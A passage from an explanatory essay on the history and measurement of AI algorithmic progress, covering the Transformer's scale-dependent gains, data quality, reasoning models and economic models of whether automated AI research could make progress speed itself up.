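The second scale-dependent change corrected an earlier mistake. Someone with more compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his co-authors at OpenAI recommended using most of the extra compute to make the model bigger. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives a model about 29 times as big and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his co-authors at DeepMind found that size and text should grow about equally, which here means about ten times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

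The two recipes perform similarly on small training runs and diverge on large ones, which may be why the error lasted two years. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that researchers found the error soon after it began to matter, and that finding it took a series of very expensive training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated what each change was worth at the compute typical of notable models in 2023.

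| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and better data or a long tail of untested improvements could explain the difference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from fewer cases. The most valuable improvements it examined tended to depend on scale, and each of those directly affected the attention mechanism.

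Byrnes uses a hypothetical case to explain why the earlier estimate gave the Transformer only a 7.2-fold gain. Suppose the Transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If the field switches to the Transformer in 2018 and then only buys more compute, Ho's analysis could still show a further tenfold improvement in methods between 2018 and 2025. One reader objected that the analysis should in principle separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, because its data include large and small models from the same year. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, it should show no progress. But the same reader noted that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

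### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

Scale dependence also makes the speed of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a new Transformer every year, each with more compute than the last. All its models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network is active for each word. In their example, this design always halves the compute needed.

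The company's methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows as the models get larger. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same methods remain twice as good from the first year on, so their growth rate is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% into the future may believe that new ideas are arriving steadily, when the growth comes from one old idea and continues only while the company keeps buying compute.

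The estimate of zero progress against ordinary Transformers assumes that the gain from a mixture of experts is constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with scale. One found a gain of about sevenfold at 10²² operations, and the other found 20-fold at 10²⁰. These sizes conflict, because the larger gain is at the smaller scale. If either study is right, though, the mixture of experts is another scale-dependent advance, which would make progress against ordinary Transformers appear positive too and slightly lengthen the list of important ideas.

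### How far to trust the extrapolation

The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and the estimates for 2023 are for 1.3 × 10²², so they depend on the curves holding at about 100,000 times as many operations as the largest runs used.

Small errors in a slope become very large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The LSTM's slope is especially doubtful because few people have tried to train large LSTMs well. The field spent years learning to scale Transformers, and similar effort might have made LSTMs look better.

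So the close match with Ho's estimate is probably partly luck. The claim that the gains are concentrated is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain, since the two main changes still supplied most of the gain throughout this range. The small-scale results also support this claim, and they require no extrapolation. Of the 7.9-fold improvement over the LSTM, the later changes contributed 1.33-fold, which leaves nearly sixfold for the original Transformer.

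Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories do. If so, the historical pattern partly reflects what researchers were looking for, so it is weaker evidence about how many good small-scale ideas exist.

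### Better data

The estimates so far measure how well a model predicts a fixed body of text. People who use a model care more about whether it can answer questions or write programs, and that depends heavily on the text it learned from.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. For example, Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, even though the two models have almost the same architecture. Qwen3 learned from much more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer material aimed at commonly tested skills. Millidge suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute, and says he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the design.

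Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest consisted of pages that a trained program had picked out as useful from far more of the web. They trained models using combinations of recipes and collections, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

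Better data brought a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain over the six years, and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each collection of data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the compute savings seem to overlap, unless noise in the tests accounts for the difference.

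Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a thousandth of the 2023 budget in the Gundlach study, and they warn that the balance could change at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring the compute saved on small models does not capture this benefit.

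The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's first recipe already used a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and text for every combination, so their experiment leaves out the two changes that account for most of the progress in Gundlach's reconstruction. Gundlach and his co-authors measured loss on one fixed dataset and ran no experiments on data. Together, the results suggest that one architecture, the Transformer, produced most of the gain in learning from a given text, and that better text has since raised test scores more than further changes to the architecture have, at least in small models.

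Data is also a more gradual source of progress, with wider collection and better filtering bringing an average gain of 1.51-fold a year. The gains weren't perfectly regular, since the Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse on these tests than the older Reddit-based collection. Most of the later collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, so filtering can't yield gains forever.

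### Two readings of the record

Byrnes concludes that the Transformer was one large idea, and that everything else in the core learning method has added a less than tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He separately counts better data, techniques for handling long documents, programming that keeps the chips busy, and changes such as reasoning that are hard to express as efficiency. He doubts that tuning software for particular chips can produce exponential growth, because a chip can never be more than 100% busy. One reader's figures support this. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, with no strong upward trend.

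To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, software optimisation 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers rather than measuring them, to show that his account could fit the total, so other combinations would also fit.

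The main objection is that the small improvements may add up to more than he allows. The reader who supplied the figures on chip use also listed about 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and his co-authors had not tested, and estimated that one of them, a new optimiser called Muon, alone gave about a twofold improvement. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they knew of several of these techniques but had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. After such comments, Byrnes raised his own estimate to tenfold, from a range of three- to fivefold.

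Anson Ho thinks progress is much faster, at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. His figure covers all stages of training, including the later ones that Byrnes counts separately. He doubts that architecture explains this pace. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold progress a year would make the newer one about a million times as efficient. He attributes most of the progress to better data and a few changes whose benefits depend on scale, but he isn't convinced that these are enough to account for his estimate.

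Part of the data effect may come from leaving some compute out of the count. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a gain of more than 30-fold only because the comparison excludes the compute used to train the large model.

This also makes progress look fastest to those who follow the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. A follower can use the leader's published ideas, and often its model's output too, so this rate is a poor measure of how quickly people have new ideas.

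### What the reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. It produces a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained it on problems with checkable answers using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the gain from reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much initial training compute to match o1, and the gains on mathematics tests were also around tenfold. The additional training probably took less than 20% more compute. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the new training and half from letting the model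 work longer on each question. Extended reasoning made answers 10 to 20 times longer, so higher costs for users partly offset what developers saved in training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether overall progress sped up as well. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four records and checks how well each curve predicts the later part. The first record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models evaluated on different tests on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The second record, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and one based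 on WeirdML, a programming benchmark.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the first three. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, which is both a level jump and a slope change. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

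Several curves that speed up gradually fit almost as well as the pair of lines, so the evidence for a faster trend is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change in the index to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but o1 came out some months later. The three accelerating measures also draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning seems to have helped much less with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph.

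The faster trend had continued two years after o1. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year.

### Insight, cascade or more spending?

Reasoning training fits the definition of an insight fairly well. One general method helped with algebra, programming and science questions, and scores improved at least somewhat on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. The first gains were also cheap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, at around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of the initial training.

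Advances also built on one another. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successful behaviour only if the model sometimes succeeds, and early language models almost never solved hard problems. Millidge counts reasoning training partly as a data breakthrough, because better training data had made models good enough to succeed sometimes. Ho thinks that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so the idea became valuable only after years of scaling. Reasoning models then made the next step easier for others. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning partly on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and its own reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the compute used for the initial training.

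More spending explains at least some of the faster trend. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning stage, and announced the result within months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025, as quoted by Epoch AI, that companies were spending very little on this stage and could get "huge gains" by raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million. A field that can multiply a small budget by ten every few months will improve quickly for a while, as the solar stills did when a new funder doubled the number of engineers.

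If increased spending fully explained the faster progress, progress should have slowed once reasoning budgets approached the size of the largest training runs. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could happen within about a year. The index had not slowed by September 2026, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of this explanation. But companies also changed their data, their methods and the amount of compute their models use to answer a question, and the index can't separate the effects of these changes. The jump seems to have come from an insight that earlier scaling had made possible. The steeper slope is harder to attribute, and nobody has run ablation experiments on reasoning models comparable to those on the Transformer.

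### Lumpy ideas and smooth curves

Progress in machine learning looks most concentrated in a few breakthroughs when researchers estimate how much training compute each advance saved. By that measure, the Transformer saved far more than any other change to the learning method, and most of the rest each cut the compute needed by less than half.

The same ideas look small when measured in years of progress, the unit AI Impacts uses, because the field moves fast. If compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold each year, the tenfold gain from reasoning equals about 11 months of progress, and even a 352-fold gain equals less than two and a half years.

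Progress at the frontier also looks gradual, because most of it has come from increases in training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. The compute used to train the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The data end soon after the first reasoning models appeared, so they mostly describe the period before those models.

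Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. Specialisation explains some of that gap, but much of it could come from the accumulated small choices that Hanson emphasised.

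The history of the Transformer supports part of each side's case in the 2008 debate. This one idea supplied most of the measured gain in how models learn, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But its estimated advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute to several hundredfold at 2023 levels, and that increase required companies to keep paying for larger training runs. They raised their spending fairly steadily, so the gains from the Transformer arrived fairly smoothly.

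## When does feedback make progress speed itself up?

Companies got most of the Transformer's gains by paying for larger training runs. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, progress might speed up even without more computers or human researchers. Such self-sustaining acceleration requires a feedback cycle to pass a threshold. The Chicago reactor is a useful first example because physicists understood its threshold exactly.

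### The Chicago reactor

Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor from layers of graphite and uranium, with removable wooden strips covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a reaction between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team began pulling out the last strip a little at a time. According to Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the strip pulled out another 12 inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

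A few uranium atoms split on their own, so a pile always contains some neutrons that can start a chain. If each neutron produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, a chain that starts with one neutron has an average of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … neutrons in all. When *k* is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Neutrons from one starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
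| 0.9994 | 1,667 |
| 1.0006 | No limit: the number doubles about every 1,156 generations |

A tiny change in *k* has such a large effect because the same multiplication happens thousands of times. Over 100 generations, a group of neutrons shrinks by 6% if *k* is 0.9994 and grows by 6% if *k* is 1.0006. After 10,000 generations, the first group has shrunk to 0.25% of its original size and the second has grown to 400 times its original size.

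How fast the reaction grows also depends on how long each generation takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the fragments of split atoms break down further. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that *k* would have been only 0.9946 without these late neutrons, so the reaction could grow only as quickly as they appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

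Software improvements, unlike fissions, all differ from one another. In 2013 Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI system or a company that meets an obstacle will look for another way forward, whereas uranium does nothing to get round a cadmium strip.

### From neutrons to research

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But it might not follow if each better machine is much harder to design than the last.

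In the research production function introduced earlier, technology's growth rate is θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so each improvement speeds up growth if λ is greater than β and slows it if λ is smaller.

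Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research and often write it as *r*. It is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds itself up when *r* is above 1. When *r* is below 1, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, whereas a reaction with *k* below 1 dies out.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. Progress slows if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and accelerates if it takes one and a half times as many.

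| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (slowing) | Months | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If λ is 1, these cases correspond to an *r* of about 0.6 and 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both, so evidence that research productivity is falling isn't enough to show whether progress will speed up. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

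In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which software would be infinitely efficient. That can't happen, so *r* must fall at some point. Eth and Davidson expect it to reach zero as software approaches the best possible use of the hardware, but they see no reason for that limit to be close to human ability.

A slowing cycle can still bring rapid change. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. An accelerating cycle, on the other hand, may not get very far. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a 60% chance that progress would accelerate once AI can do all AI research, but estimate only about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would fit into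 one year.

### How strong is the cycle now?

AI does not yet do all the research, so the strength of the current cycle depends on several links: better training methods produce more capable models, more capable models help with research, and research produces better methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cycle's strength by multiplying the elasticities of these links. For example, if 1% better methods make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models make research produce 0.8% more improvements, the strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

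Existing methods also affect how easy it is to find new ones, even without help from AI. In the research equation, this effect has an elasticity of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above 1.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and his co-authors rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of training and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
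- Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute.
- The amount that one more point on the index adds to research effort is unknown.

Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

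They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

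The 9% figure is probably too high as an average, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and his co-authors note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The overview *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

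The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The table shows how the threshold changes with the growth rate of training efficiency, assuming research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If progress is tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining which side of the threshold AI research is on.

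### Estimates of the return to software research

Other researchers have tried to estimate *r* from the history of software, usually by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. In one of their rougher estimates, Eth and Davidson divide the 28% yearly improvement of a typical algorithm on large problems by the 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an *r* of 4. Their overall estimate for AI software is 1 to 4, partly because efficiency measures miss some new abilities. If the amount of hardware is fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

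*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds that *r* is often above 1, but concludes that the data are weak and the models are probably wrong in important ways. A central problem is that computing power also grew quickly in the years these estimates cover. If some of the improvement came from having more computers to experiment with, dividing all of it by the growth in researchers makes *r* too high.

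Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions another assumption of the standard equation, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

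For progress to speed itself up, AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central *r* | Range |
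|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Tadepalli | AI capability | 3.45 | 0.6 to 8.2 |

The capability figure is based on the length of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to software. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling brings about 60% of the remaining work within reach of AI. Real AI research may contain a larger share of very long tasks than METR's 96 examples. If so, capability would be improving more slowly by this measure.

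When Tadepalli drew random values from the plausible range of each input, efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of draws, capability passed its threshold in 85%, and both passed in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Both passed in none of the draws where efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in its fastest fifth.

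Tadepalli's model leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments, so it could overstate the prospects for acceleration. It also includes AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain, which could understate those prospects.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method before they know whether it works. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional computers, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

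Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace compute in research. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which companies change their compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages changes by 1%. A higher elasticity means that labour and compute can replace each other more easily. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are.

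The result depends almost entirely on what counts as the input. When Whitfill and Wu used total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. When they used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so more labour would be useless without more experiments. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require β to be negative, meaning that even a constant number of human researchers would produce ever-faster growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

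The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second version because that number is the input being studied.

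Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could get around a shortage of experiments. Better methods reduce the cost of training, so they should make experiments cheaper too. Researchers can also learn from small models. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also design better experiments, find mistakes in them before they run and stop unpromising ones early.

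More efficient training doesn't speed up research if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten full-scale runs a year. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, the company will probably use the same compute to train a better one, which still leaves it with only ten runs. Small-scale tests help more, but if researchers always test at a thousandth of full scale, the number of tests increases only once. To keep research accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

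Large training runs also take months, which limits how soon a better model can start work on the next one. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter while leaving a tenfold gain to improve the model. They expect training time to delay acceleration rather than prevent it.

### Compute for training

If the benefit of a better method grows with training compute, a company may need larger training runs to get the full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality above the amount of compute adds nothing. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising quality from 10 to 1,000 has no effect until the company buys more compute.

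A milder version of this problem is likely, given the evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where methods progress half as fast with training compute held constant. Estimates of *r* would also halve, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models would fall from 1.9 to just under 1. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

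Anson Ho of Epoch AI now thinks earlier estimates of *r* used rates of software progress that were too low, which makes acceleration look less likely than it should. He thinks they also counted gains from scaling up a few old ideas as the result of researchers' work, which makes acceleration look more likely than it should. On balance, he considers a software-only acceleration less likely than he did before examining the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out.

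The main reply is that researchers may have neglected methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute, and could now look for them. Ho suspects these methods are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. University researchers have always had good reason to look because their budgets are small, which supports Ho's suspicion. But a large supply of capable AI researchers could search far more thoroughly than universities have.

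### Data

Progress in AI has also relied on more and better data. Forethought argues that a data shortage would slow the feedback cycle but not stop it from accelerating. Better methods let a model learn the same thing from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Companies now improve their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and turning complex human-built software into exercises. These methods will help much less once AI is better than the experts. AI systems would then have to produce better examples than any they had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Since better data seems to have brought much of the recent progress, forecasts based on past trends may be too optimistic about progress after AI surpasses the experts.

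AI would also have trouble learning about its own inventions. Current models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written many tutorials, answers and programs that explain or use it. A method that an AI system invented last week would have no such material. Until models can learn from far fewer examples, they might be worse at using new methods than old ones.

Forethought's main argument is that these problems make each step harder by about the same proportion. If steps that would have taken 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months each take 50% longer, they take 3, 2.3 and 1.7 months, so each step is still faster than the one before.

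This depends on the proportion staying the same. If the first step is unaffected but the second takes 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times as long, then the steps take 2, 2.3 and 2.5 months, and progress slows down. Making good data could plausibly get harder in this way, since AI systems would be moving further from anything people could check. But in many areas, companies already use data close to the best that human experts can produce, and progress has not obviously slowed there. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time the whole process takes.

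### Buying more of what runs out

The argument so far assumes that companies can't get more computers, but better AI earns them more money, which they can spend on hardware and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic feedback cycles add to the research feedback cycle. On the same scale, progress speeds itself up if the total strength exceeds 1, so a research cycle of 0.7 and economic cycles of 0.4 would together be enough.

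Economic cycles are slower because companies need time to build data centres and power supplies. These cycles also depend on investors and local politics. According to figures that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. A combined cycle could therefore pass the threshold and still take years to produce large changes.

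### A spurt that stalls

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster on a chip, but the value of a new model design may be unclear until someone trains a large model with it. If AI improves only the parts that are easy to check, progress can speed up for a while and then stall.

Cunningham and his co-authors describe this with the equation

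1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of two necessary processes, and *A* is overall efficiency. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so the equation adds the costs of the two processes.

Suppose training a model costs 100 units, of which 99 go to a process that AI can improve and 1 goes to a process it can't. As in the accelerating example above, the first halving of the larger cost takes two papers, and each later halving takes one and a half times as many as the one before. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to overall efficiency.

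| Halving | Cost AI can reduce | Cost AI can't reduce | Months for this halving | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99 | 1 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 3rd | 24.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 5th | 6.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 117% |
| 7th | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 87% |
| 9th | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 11th | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 4% |

A process that initially accounts for only 1% of the cost limits the total gain to 100-fold. Progress looks like self-sustaining acceleration for the first five halvings, but growth has almost stopped by the eleventh. Someone could see the stall coming by tracking the two costs separately, since overall efficiency gives little warning.

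A process may also have its own low limit on improvement, as tuning software for chips does. Similarly, in METR's tests of AI agents on a small training program, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per attempt.

Progress could also accelerate in only a narrow set of abilities. AI systems might become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming equally good at work that is hard to check. The cycle would continue, because it requires only the abilities that help with AI research, but the rest of the economy would benefit much less. Some of this progress could still spread, for example if an AI system found a method that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples.

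### What an insight could change

An insight can greatly speed up research without pushing it over the threshold. When AI does all the research, growth is proportional to θ × *A*^(λ−β), where θ is research efficiency. A tool that raises θ tenfold makes growth ten times faster at first, but if λ is below β, growth then slows, as in the earlier example.

To change that, an insight would have to affect λ or β. Suppose β is 0.8 and λ is 0.7, because AI researchers often duplicate one another's work. Someone then finds a better way to divide research among them, which raises λ to 0.9. By the time technology had improved 100-fold, growth would be 58% faster than at the start, rather than 37% slower without the discovery. After the first doubling, though, growth would have changed by only about 7% in either case, so small differences around the threshold would take a long time to show, as in the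 reactor.

The same insight can therefore have different effects at different times. In a reactor, raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.9012 hardly matters, because each starting neutron then leads to 10.1 neutrons instead of 10. But if *k* starts at 0.9994, the same increase takes it to 1.0006, and the reaction grows without limit. If AI research is close to its threshold, an idea of ordinary size could push it across, and people looking back might credit that idea with all the improvements that brought research so close.

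An insight could also relieve a bottleneck. In the two-process example, growth would pick up again if someone found a way for AI to improve the second process. A method for predicting the results of large training runs from ever-smaller ones would ease a shortage of compute for experiments, and a method for learning from far fewer examples would ease a shortage of data. Each would help much less if something else was holding research back, so even a very general idea could have a disappointing effect for years.

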